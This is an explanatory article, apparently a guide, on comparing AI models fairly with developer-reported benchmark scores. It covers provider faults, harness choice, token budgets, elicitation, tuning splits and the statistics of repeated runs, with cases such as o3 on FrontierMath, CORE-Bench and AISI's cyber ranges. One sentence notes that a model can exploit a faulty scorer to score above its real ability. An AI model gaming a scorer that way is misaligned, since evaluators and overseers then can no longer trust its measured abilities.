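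Providers were noticeably worse at serving GLM-4.6, a newer model, than the established Qwen3. New models often come with bugs that providers fix in the weeks after release, when evaluators most want to test them. Scores also depend on the format of the request. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified when evaluators use its newer Responses interface, and the Chinese developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the common standard on tau-bench, a test with simulated customers. Both figures come from developers promoting their own interfaces, but an evaluator can check them by running a few tasks through both interfaces.

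A model may also run in a degraded state without producing any error messages. A provider may store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory (quantisation), which can degrade its performance. A bug in the software that runs the model, or the wrong template for turning a conversation into model input, can also degrade it. The International Network advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's reported scores or other published evaluations, and to investigate any substantial discrepancy. The developer's score helps evaluators check whether the model is running properly, even if they don't fully trust it as a measure of ability.

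The developer's own service is the natural reference, but an evaluator may not want to send private questions there. To avoid doing so when testing DeepSeek-V3.2 on FrontierMath, Epoch AI first ran public benchmarks on both DeepSeek's service and Fireworks, another provider, and found that the model performed equally well on each. It then sent the private problems only to Fireworks. So many requests failed that Epoch AI took a random sample of 100 problems and retried each until it finished, accepting a larger margin of error.

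Evaluators have little time to retry failed requests around a release. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 on the private Tier 4 problems in July 2025, errors in xAI's service affected 8 of the 48 problems, and most of those were counted as wrong. Grok 4's score of 2% therefore partly reflects how reliable xAI's service was that month.

### Scoring stays the same, but generation may vary

Most of these settings affect how the model generates its answers, while the scorer grades them. The International Network treats generation and scoring differently. Scoring must always be comparable, so evaluators should use the same criteria, marking schemes and graders for every model. If a strict grader marks one model's essays and a lenient grader marks another's, the difference in scores may come entirely from the graders.

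How far to standardise generation depends on the purpose. An evaluator who wants to know whether a particular prompt works better for a particular model should hold all the prompts and settings constant. If the purpose is to find out what each of two models can do, a model that often misreads the standard instructions would score low mainly because they didn't suit it. The evaluator may then give each model the prompt and settings that suit it best, if the evaluator records what it tried and why. OpenAI recommends labelling such a result as a comparison between systems, because both the model and the setup differ.

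This freedom can bias the comparison. An evaluator who spends a week improving the prompt for one model and an hour on the prompt for the other will favour the first, even if the scoring is identical. A shared prompt avoids this but, like a shared harness, may suit one model better, so the evaluator has to choose an approach before seeing which model comes out ahead. An evaluator checking a developer's number, however, has to match generation as well as scoring, because the developer's claim is about what the model did under particular conditions.

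The distinction also determines how evaluators can fix mistakes. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. The grader was wrong for one, so Epoch AI could regrade the models' saved answers. The problem statement was wrong for the other, so Epoch AI had to run the corrected problem on every model that had scored over 10%. An evaluator with saved answers can easily rescore them when the scorer changes. A change to the prompt or budget requires new runs, and the developer may have already withdrawn the old model.

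### The matching procedure

The steps below combine the International Network's advice on running and debugging tests with what Epoch AI and CAISI do in practice.

1. Collect the baseline's stated settings from the system card or technical report, the benchmark's public code and, if possible, the developer's staff. Save a dated copy of the page that gives the score.
2. List the settings that the developer left out. Choose a value for each, write down the reason, and mark those that could plausibly move the score.
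3. Reproduce the baseline on a small subset of the tasks. If the tasks are private or expensive, use a public benchmark for which the developer has also reported a score.
4. Investigate a large gap. Read what the model did, particularly on failed tasks, and look for cut-off replies, misread instructions, refusals and provider errors. Then change one setting at a time.
5. Freeze the settings. Record the model version, provider, code version, prompts, generation settings and scoring rules under a single version number.
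6. Run the full set without further changes, and keep complete logs of the answers and the scoring.

The first step needs a date because published scores can change. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its comparison figures included a score of 87.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Within three hours the figure had fallen to 78%, and Fortune (2026) found it at 83% the next day. Even two evaluators who copied the score on the same afternoon could have started from baselines almost ten points apart. OpenAI had also raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a later test from ARC Prize, from 98.6% in the draft it gave journalists to 99.99% in the live announcement. A spokesperson said that adjustments between draft and final version were normal.

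In the third step, the size of the subset determines which problems the check can find. The International Network suggests using its "exploratory set", a handful of tasks set aside for first experiments, and gives two to five as an example. That is enough to catch a broken setup. A model with a true success rate of 80% would fail five randomly chosen tasks in a row about once in 3,000 tries (0.2<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.0003), so five failures almost certainly mean something is wrong. But four successes out of five would be unsurprising for a model with a true success rate of either 60% or 80%. To detect a moderate loss of quality, the evaluator needs dozens of tasks or several public benchmarks.

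The fourth step can go wrong if the evaluator treats the developer's number as the right answer. Suppose its first result is 10 points too low because the provider cuts off long replies. The evaluator then tries a more generous scorer, which raises the result by 10 points to match the developer's. The setup now contains two errors that cancel out on this benchmark but may not on the next one. The evaluator should therefore change a setting only when the records of the runs show a fault or when it learns what the developer actually used. It should also do this work on tasks that it won't use for the final score. Otherwise it may choose settings that suit those particular tasks.

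### The gap between two o3 scores

OpenAI's o3 is the best-known case of a baseline that an outsider couldn't match. OpenAI demonstrated the model in December 2024 with a FrontierMath score that Fortune (2025) gave as "a shade over 25%", when other models solved less than 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. On 18 April, Epoch AI published its own result for the released model, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported as close to 10%. Many readers took this to mean that OpenAI had exaggerated.

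OpenAI's December chart contained two figures for o3. Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, noted that one was at most 10% and the other at least 25%. Epoch AI didn't know what the higher figure meant, and Glazer suggested that it could involve tools, a better harness, extreme amounts of computing or a majority vote over many answers. OpenAI's Mark Chen said during the demonstration that o3 passed 25% with "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used a great deal of computing while answering. TechCrunch's report, reprinted by BusinessGhana, pointed out that the lower figure matches what Epoch AI later found.

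Epoch AI offered three possible explanations on its benchmark page for why its result differed from OpenAI's. OpenAI may have used a more powerful internal harness, more computing power, or a different set of problems. OpenAI had 180 problems from a November 2024 version of FrontierMath, while Epoch AI tested on 290 from February 2025.

The change in difficulty is unlikely to be the main cause of the roughly 15-point difference. A note in Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* gives the mix of difficulty in each version. The three tiers, from easiest to hardest, made up 25%, 50% and 25% of the earlier version, and 20%, 40% and 40% of the later one. Suppose a model scores *S* on the earlier mix and solves a share *h* of the hardest problems. If it does as well on each tier in the later version as in the earlier one, its expected score on the later mix is 0.8*S* + 0.2*h*.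 With *S* at 25%, that is at least 20%, even if the model solves none of the hardest problems, so the new mix would account for at most 5 of the 15 points. However, the problems within a tier may also have become harder, and OpenAI's 180 may not have followed the announced mix exactly.

The released o3 was also a different model from the December preview. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that it had been tuned for chat and other product uses and couldn't use as much computing. On ARC-AGI-1, the preview scored 76% with limited computing and 88% with far more, while the released model scored 53% at medium effort. These scores support the idea that customers got a weaker model than the one OpenAI had demonstrated, but they can't show how much weaker it was at mathematics, because OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset and had not trained the released model on it directly.

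OpenAI reported a FrontierMath score of 32% for the smaller o3-mini, while Epoch AI measured 11%. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch AI's explanation, which again mentions the harness, the amount of computing and the set of problems, and adds: "We lack full insight into their methods." Since o3 and o3-mini showed similar gaps, the replacement of the o3 preview probably wasn't the only cause. OpenAI's harness and computing budget most likely account for much of the difference, although only OpenAI could have confirmed this, by repeating its test with Epoch AI's settings.

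Both o3 scores can therefore be correct. The higher one showed what OpenAI could do with a preview model and a large budget, and the lower one showed what a customer could expect. The problem was comparing the higher score with other models' ordinary results. Both scores are now out of date. By June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 87% on the corrected version of the same three tiers.

### Comparisons that survive a change of test

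An evaluator can avoid many of these problems by running every model itself, but it still has to keep old and new results comparable when the test changes, as METR did with its time horizons. In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. METR also changed or removed tasks with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy shortcuts, and moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to the AI Security Institute's Inspect.

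METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using the new tasks and software. Estimates for individual models changed somewhat, and the trend since 2023 became about 20% faster, with horizons doubling roughly every 4.3 months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps the 1.0 and 1.1 results as separate series so that readers don't join points from different tests into one line.

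Two months later, METR had to correct a mistake in its statistics. It calculates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, and the mistake was in the regularisation, which keeps the curve from following sparse data too closely. The fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones (METR, 2026). The horizons changed even though the models, tasks and answers were the same, so the method of analysis is also a setting that has to match. This error is worse than one that shifts every score by the same proportion, because it also distorts the trend.

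The new series may not last long. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even the enlarged task suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the strongest models solve so many of the tasks that the suite can hardly distinguish between them. Adding longer tasks will require another round of retesting.

CAISI's comparisons of American and Chinese models use both kinds of matching. In September 2025, CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones and found the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek V3.1. It used the same method to evaluate Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and published the scores beside those of the American and DeepSeek models. CAISI has since evaluated newer Chinese models, including Kimi K3, which it tested for its ability to exploit software flaws.

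In 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 on cloud processors it had rented itself, so it had to rule out faults in its setup. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings for temperature, system prompt, length limits and maximum reasoning, and first reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond. For agent tasks it then used Inspect's standard ReAct agent, a simple harness in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. Each task had a fixed budget of 500,000 weighted tokens on SWE-bench Verified and 1 million on two other tests. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, including two with tasks that had never been public, and concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models.

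The GPQA-Diamond check is good evidence that the model was answering normally. It is weaker evidence about the agent tests, because a model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly while a fault in the template garbles its requests to use tools. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) reports that some critics argued private benchmarks are biased against open-weight models, whose developers can't prepare for them. But keeping the tasks private is meant to prevent such preparation, and American developers face the same restriction unless they have had some access to the tasks. CAISI also said it had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, which would stop it from dropping tests on which DeepSeek did well. A stronger complaint is that outsiders can't inspect a private benchmark for faulty tasks or scoring, and CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the result.

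"The same budget" can also mean either the same amount of money or the same number of tokens. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models the same 68 unsolved mathematics problems, the same published harness and $300 per problem. The program Lean checks every proof, so scoring doesn't depend on who marks the answer. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and the other models solved none. Giving each model the same number of tokens would have been a different test, because a cheaper model can produce more tokens for the same money. A dollar budget shows what a user can get for a given price, but the comparison changes whenever a developer changes its prices. A token budget removes the effect of prices, but a model that reasons at length may run out sooner than one that reasons briefly.

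### What to conclude when settings are missing

Developers sometimes keep their settings secret or no longer have a complete record of them. If the old model is still available, the evaluator's best option is to run it again alongside the new one and compare those two scores instead of using the published baseline. Evaluators couldn't do this with the o3 preview, which OpenAI never released.

When a published result omits a setting, the evaluator can test a range of plausible values. Suppose that a developer reports 50% for its old model without stating the reasoning effort, and the evaluator finds that a new model scores between 62% and 70% depending on the effort. The new model scores higher at every setting tested, so the missing detail probably doesn't affect the ranking. If the new model had scored between 45% and 58%, the evaluator could not tell which model was better. Developers usually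 want to publish a flattering number, so the old model's score probably came from favorable settings. A new model that beats that score with modest settings is therefore stronger evidence of improvement than a lower score would be of decline.

Reproducing a developer's score shows that the score is attainable under the evaluator's settings, even if the developer used different ones. Epoch AI compared developers' reported GPQA-Diamond scores with its own and found no statistically significant difference for any of the top models it examined. Large exaggeration is therefore unlikely on that test, at least for those models. This conclusion doesn't extend to agent tests, where the harness and budget affect scores far more.

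An evaluator that fails to reproduce a score can report that it couldn't reach the published number with the checkpoint, tools and budget it had. After testing o3-mini, Glazer went slightly further and wrote that Epoch AI was "pretty sure" that the public had no way to get the higher performance. That was a useful warning to customers, but OpenAI could still have measured its number honestly. To call the developer's score false, an evaluator would need the original settings, or at least the developer's records of what the model did.

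## How effort to draw out ability changes the score

Identical settings do not always give two models an equal chance. A harness can suit one model better than another, and a token limit can stop only one of them partway through a task. Evaluators address this through elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's ability. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists common techniques: writing prompts that encourage the model to plan, giving it tools such as a command line, letting it refine its work in a harness, and generating several answers and choosing the best. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

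### A harness that reversed a ranking

CORE-Bench Hard tests whether an agent can reproduce published research. The agent gets a paper's code, installs the software needed to run it, runs it and answers questions about the results. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that compares AI agents, runs the test on 45 papers. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes the two harnesses the project first used: CORE-Agent, written for this task by the benchmark's creators, and a general-purpose harness written by the leaderboard team. GPT-5 reproduced 27% of the papers with CORE-Agent and 11% with the general-purpose harness, according to the leaderboard's page for *CORE-Bench Hard*.

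In December 2025, Nicholas Carlini told the team that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, than with CORE-Agent. The team checked his results and published them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

| Model | Score with CORE-Agent | Score with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
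| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score from 19 papers to 35 and cut the cost of the run from $169 to $87. An evaluator would have ranked it below the older Opus 4.1 using only CORE-Agent, but far above it using only Claude Code. Each score comes from a single run, so Opus 4.1's loss of four papers after the switch could be chance, but Opus 4.5's gain of 16 is too large for that. Opus 4.5's score with Claude Code later rose to 95%, but only because the team corrected grading errors.

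The team isn't sure why the harness mattered so much. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may help weaker models and hinder stronger ones. If the first explanation is right, outside evaluators have a lasting problem, because a neutral harness will disadvantage some models whenever developers train models for their own harnesses.

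In February, METR (2026) found no such benefit on its own tasks. It measured Opus 4.5's time horizon with Claude Code and with ReAct, and GPT-5's with Codex and with Triframe. Triframe is more elaborate than ReAct because, before each action, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. METR then resampled its data to see how much the results depended on chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

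Claude Code and Codex may have had a handicap in this test. People mostly use them interactively and check in on the work, but METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex still often finished by offering the user more help. METR also thought extra prompting not to give up early might improve the results moderately. A shortage of tokens probably didn't lower the scores, because raising Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon.

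Both studies tested Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, so the different outcomes probably come from the tasks or from the harness Claude Code was compared with. CORE-Agent may have been a poor fit for Opus 4.5, and ReAct a better one. A developer's own harness is therefore not always the strongest, and an evaluator has to try it to find out.

### Which harness supports which claim

With one shared harness, an evaluator can claim that model A did better than model B in that harness. This comparison is the cheapest and the easiest to repeat, but the CORE-Bench ranking shows that it may reveal little about which model is more capable.

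Testing models on a fixed set of harnesses supports a stronger claim than testing them on one. If model A beats model B in all of them, the ranking probably doesn't depend on the harness. If the order changes, the evaluator can report that too. The evaluator has to choose the set before seeing the results, or it could keep adding harnesses until its favourite model won. Even a set of two helps, because either harness alone may favour one model. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe.

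To support a claim about what one model can do, evaluators need the best harness available. OpenAI considers a custom harness for every model and task ideal for this purpose but currently impractical. Testing two models, each with its best harness, compares the combined systems of model and harness rather than the models alone.

Equal token budgets don't remove the effect of the harness, because harnesses use tokens differently. Triframe calls the model many times before each action, so a million tokens usually allows fewer actions than in ReAct. An evaluator can check whether this matters by plotting how many tasks each combination of model and harness completes at each level of token use. If one combination is still completing tasks when its tokens run out, the shared budget may be too small for it.

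### What a larger budget adds

The best-known example of a token budget that was too small comes from AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an agent tries to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. OpenAI reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on the ranges by up to 59%, with no plateau at the highest budget. The 59% is presumably a relative gain, so a model that averaged 10 steps with the smaller budget would average about 16 with the larger one.

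McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, later analysed five models on The Last Ones and found three still improving at 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, apparently because it could not complete the remaining steps, and Claude Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score. The curves for some older models are less certain because AISI ran them 15 times up to 10 million tokens but only five times up to 100 million.

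Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole range, in 3 of 10 attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that by August 2026, the best two models had done so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 1 of 10. All these attempts had a limit of 100 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it had tested could complete the range with a limit below 30 million tokens, so a limit of 10 million would have hidden this ability.

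A model can use such a budget only if the harness keeps track of the work. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once, and the record of a long task eventually outgrows it. Compaction replaces the older part of the record with a summary, and it improved GPT-5.5's results in OpenAI's simulated cyberattacks. McFadyen and colleagues had each model write its own summary whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window among their models. Without compaction, an agent may lose track of what it has already tried, and extra tokens then help little.

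The benefit of a larger budget varies a lot between fields. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, using the same ReAct-style harness. They ran each model ten times on each task, and in half of these attempts they told the model whether each answer it submitted was right. The table shows the average gain when they raised the budget from the top of the range that published evaluations typically use.

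| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

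Raising HealthBench's budget more than 600-fold had almost no effect on the score, so a small budget doesn't always make a score misleading. The small gains on the two programming tests partly reflect the high starting point. AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on those tests by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only 12 of its problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

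Some of the gain also comes from extra guesses. Models could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models learned whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when they didn't. The higher figure is relevant when a user can check the result, for example by running a program. Someone who asks a factual question usually can't check the answer that way, and will gain less from a larger budget.

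### Why a rising score is a lower bound

Let *S*(*t*) be the share of attempts that have succeeded by the time they have used *t* tokens. *S* can't fall as *t* grows, because an attempt that has succeeded stays a success. An evaluator who stops at a budget of *B* tokens reports *S*(*B*), which counts attempts that would have succeeded with more tokens as failures. If *S* is still rising at *B*, the model's success rate with a larger budget is higher than the reported score, but only a longer test can show how much higher.

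McFadyen and colleagues use the last doubling of the budget to decide whether a curve is still rising. They divide the gain from that doubling by log<sub>10</sub>2, about 0.3, to get the gain per tenfold increase, and treat anything below 1 percentage point as a plateau. A model that goes from 40% at 5 million tokens to 42% at 10 million is gaining about 6.6 points per tenfold increase, so its 42% is a lower bound.

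A plateau does not prove that the model has reached its limit, because a better harness might raise the whole curve. The lower bound also depends on how the evaluator counts successes. If only the final answer counts, a longer attempt can lower the score, because the model may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. McFadyen and colleagues saw this most on HealthBench. The score is a lower bound on ability only if the successes are genuine, since a model that exploits a faulty scorer can score above its real ability.

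Small token budgets especially distort time horizons. AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. For the best models on AISI's shorter cyber tasks, the time horizon at 80% success was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is rough because it exceeds the length of the longest task in the suite, which AISI gives as 12 hours.

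The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Newer models generally make better use of extra tokens than older ones, so a small budget narrows the gap between their scores. AISI estimates that the past year's trend in cyber time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Evaluators who compare old and new models should therefore test both across the same wide range of budgets and publish the curves of score against budget.

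### The cost of a success

A low success rate can still matter if attempts are cheap. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, someone who keeps trying needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so the expected cost per success is *c*/*p*. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. If a model succeeded at a task in 5% of such attempts, the expected cost per success would be $10/0.05, or $200. A specialist who charged $2,000 for the same work would cost ten times as much. For a 95% chance of at least one success, the user would need 59 attempts, which would cost $590.

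This calculation assumes that the user can recognise a success for free. If an expert has to check every attempt for $50, the cost per success rises to $60/0.05, or $1,200. It also assumes that failures do no harm, whereas a failed attack on a real network may alert the defenders. Finally, it assumes that the 5% success rate applies to the task in question. A model that scores 5% on a set of 100 tasks may solve five of them every time and the other 95 never, so repeated attempts at one of the 95 would only waste money. The evaluator needs several attempts at each task to distinguish this pattern from a 5% chance of success on every task.

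The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on these tests, proposed cost per success as a guide to choosing a budget. With a very small budget almost nothing succeeds, so each success is expensive. As the budget grows, the cost per success falls, then rises again as more of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests looking for the budget where the cost per success is lowest.

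That budget may be far too small to show what the model can do. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. At an assumed price of 20 cents per million tokens, if every attempt uses its full budget, each success would cost $8 with the smaller budget and about $33 with the larger one. But an evaluator who used only the smaller budget would miss any task that needs more tokens. In AISI's tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

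### How tuning inflates a score

Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions correctly half the time, and an evaluator tries 20 prompts that all work equally well. Chance alone will spread the scores around 50%, and the best of the 20 will typically be about 59%. Reporting that score would overstate the model's accuracy by about nine points. A harness can also inflate the score by fitting the test too closely, for instance if its instructions solve a difficulty that occurs only in those tasks.

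The remedy is to report results only on tasks that played no part in the tuning. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing the tasks into three sets that don't overlap:

- **Exploratory set:** two to five tasks, for first experiments.
- **Tuning set:** roughly 70–80% of the tasks, for choosing prompts, settings and other parts of the setup.
- **Evaluation set:** the remaining 20–30%, which the evaluator doesn't look at until the tuning is finished.

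The percentages are only a starting point, because the number of tasks in each set matters more. An evaluator with 10,000 questions doesn't need 7,000 of them for tuning. But with CORE-Bench's 45 papers, the evaluation set would have only 9 to 14, and a single paper would move the score by 7 to 11 points. In that case, it may be better to tune on a similar benchmark and keep all 45 papers for the final test.

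The split also makes it harder to compare results with a published baseline. A developer's score on all the tasks can't be compared directly with an outside score on a quarter of them, because that quarter may be easier or harder than the rest. The evaluator needs the developer's results for each task, or has to run the old model on the same evaluation set.

Some failures have so little to do with ability that an evaluator may reasonably fix them even during the final test. In early guidelines, METR called these failures spurious and gave the example of a bug that cuts off the task's instructions. If the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea, the evaluator may try to help it on the tuning tasks but should not correct the failure in the final test. If the model scores much higher on the tuning tasks than on the final ones, METR treats the gap as a sign of overfitting, especially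 if the model also fails in different ways on the two sets. METR based its categories of failure on experience with evaluations and had not tested them experimentally. An evaluator comparing models also has to make the same kinds of repair for each one.

### OpenAI's request for a Codex baseline

OpenAI advises evaluators on how to get the strongest performance from its models. It asks them for a baseline run in Codex so that they don't rely only on a bare connection to the model. This makes sense because many users will work with the models through Codex, and an evaluator whose own harness does much worse has probably underestimated what those users can do. The request also guards against a developer's temptation to let a poor harness make a dangerous model look weak.

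But the request gives OpenAI a say in how outsiders test its models. OpenAI can train its models to work well in Codex and can change Codex between releases, so a higher baseline may reflect a better harness instead of a better model. The problem is greater if evaluators also use Codex to compare OpenAI's models with competitors' models. Evaluators can inspect Codex's code and keep using the same version, but that doesn't make it equally suitable for every model. Codex also may not be the best harness available, since Triframe did at least as well in METR's tests of GPT-5.

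A request to use Codex does not have to decide the main result. OpenAI gave METR (2026) a guide to setting up Codex for its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR still measured the model's behaviour in its own ReAct harness. An evaluator can reasonably agree to run the model in Codex if it states the version used, keeps its own harness and publishes both scores. A higher score in Codex would show that the evaluator's harness was limiting the model's score, while a lower one would make the evaluator's own result the better estimate of what the model can do.

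## How runs are repeated, isolated and compared

Two runs with the same checkpoint, harness and budget usually give different scores. An evaluator needs to know how large a gap chance alone could produce before it looks for another cause, such as mismatched settings.

### Why a repeated run gives a different score

A model normally picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it computes. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable token, but the answer can still vary between runs because of how providers batch requests.

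The cause is rounding. A computer rounds its result after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If it keeps three significant figures, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. A provider processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which its chips add numbers. The effect on a token's score is tiny, but it can reverse the ranking of two tokens that are almost tied, and the model then continues from a different text. An agent that works for hundreds of steps has many chances to diverge this way.

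Tools add more variation, because a download may fail or a program may time out in one attempt but not the next. If another model grades the answers, its grade for the same answer can vary too.

### More trials or more tasks

A score depends on luck in which tasks were chosen as well as in how the trials went, because another equally fair set of tasks would have been slightly easier or harder.

Let *p* be the model's true success rate on a task. The variation between trials, *W*, is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over all tasks. The variation between tasks, *B*, is the variance of *p* from one task to another. With *n* tasks and *K* trials of each, the standard error of the average score is

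√((*B* + *W*/*K*) / *n*)

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. About 95% of measured scores fall within two standard errors of that value.

In an invented example, a model succeeds 90% of the time on 125 of 200 tasks and 10% of the time on the other 75. Its true average success rate is 60%, *W* is 0.09 and *B* is 0.15. The table also shows a benchmark with 1,000 tasks in the same proportions.

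| Tasks | Trials per task | Total attempts | Standard error for similar tasks (points) | Standard error for these tasks only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

Running a hundred trials per task instead of one costs a hundred times as much, but reduces the standard error only from 3.5 to 2.7 points, because averaging over *K* trials divides the within-task variance *W* by *K* and doesn't change the between-task variance *B*. Using five times as many tasks, with one trial each, reduces the standard error to 1.5 points. More trials therefore can't replace more tasks if the evaluator wants to know how good the model is at this kind of work.

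The last column leaves out *B* and applies when measuring how well the model does on these particular tasks. In that case, extra trials help as much as extra tasks. Epoch AI's 16 runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA-Diamond show the difference *B* makes. Even if all the variation had come from trials, 16 runs of 198 questions would have brought the standard error below one point. Epoch AI still reported a margin of 3 points, most of which must reflect the limited number of questions.

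A common mistake is to treat 200 tasks with five trials each as 1,000 separate results. In the invented example, this would give a standard error of 1.5 points when the correct figure is 2.9. To avoid this, the evaluator can average the five trials for each task, then divide the standard deviation of the 200 averages by √200.

Tasks can also be related. Ten programming problems from the same software project may all depend on whether the model can install that project, so the model tends to pass or fail them together. Evaluators allow for this with clustered standard errors. They subtract the overall average from each task's score and add up the differences within each group of related tasks. They then square each group's total, add the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of tasks. If all groups have *m* tasks and the correlation between scores in a group is *r*, the clustered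 standard error is about √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) times the ordinary one. With 200 tasks in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, a standard error of 3.5 points grows to 6.7. The 200 tasks then give about as much information as 54 unrelated ones. The method needs a fair number of groups, so it doesn't work for a benchmark with only two or three.

### Comparing two runs task by task

Two runs on the same tasks share most of their task-to-task variation, which an evaluator can use to make a comparison much more precise. In another invented example, a developer reports that its model solved 82% of 200 tasks. An outside evaluator runs the same model on the same tasks and gets 76%.

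If the evaluator has only the two percentages, it must treat the runs as separate samples. The standard error of the gap is then √(0.82 × 0.18/200 + 0.76 × 0.24/200), or about 4.1 points. The 6-point gap is only 1.5 standard errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 14 points, so the result is inconclusive.

The developer then releases its result for each task, and the evaluator compares the two lists.

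| | Evaluator's run solved it | Evaluator's run failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's run solved it | 144 | 20 |
| Developer's run failed it | 8 | 28 |

The two runs had the same result on 172 tasks, so the gap comes entirely from the other 28. The model solved 20 of these in the developer's run and the other 8 in the evaluator's, a difference of 12 tasks, or 6 points. The paired standard error is √(20 + 8 − 12²/200)/200, or about 2.6 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 11 points. If success on each of the 28 tasks had been equally likely to fall in either run, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about 3.6% of the time. The gap is therefore statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though a cautious evaluator would still want to repeat the run.

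If the model had solved 40 tasks only in the developer's run and 28 only in the evaluator's, the scores would still have been 82% and 76%, but the paired standard error would have been 4.1 points and the gap inconclusive. Nobody can tell the two cases apart without task-level results, so developers should release an identifier and a result for each task along with the headline score. They don't need to publish the questions or answers.

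If both sides ran several trials, the evaluator subtracts one side's average from the other's for each task, then calculates the standard error of those differences, still clustering related tasks. A clear gap shows only that chance is an unlikely explanation, so the evaluator then has to check whether the settings matched.

### Why pass@1 and pass@5 are different measures

Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, averaged over the tasks, so pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. Using pass@*k* gave GPT-5 Pro a higher combined score on FrontierMath.

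The evaluator could estimate pass@5 by running exactly five trials per task and checking whether any succeeded, but that estimate is noisy. It is better to run more trials and work out what an average group of five would have done. With *n* trials of a task, of which *c* succeeded, the estimate for the task is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The bottom of the fraction counts all possible groups of *k* trials, and the top counts the groups that contain only failures. With 10 trials and 3 successes, there are 252 groups of five, and 21 of them contain only failures. The estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%, while pass@1 is 30%.

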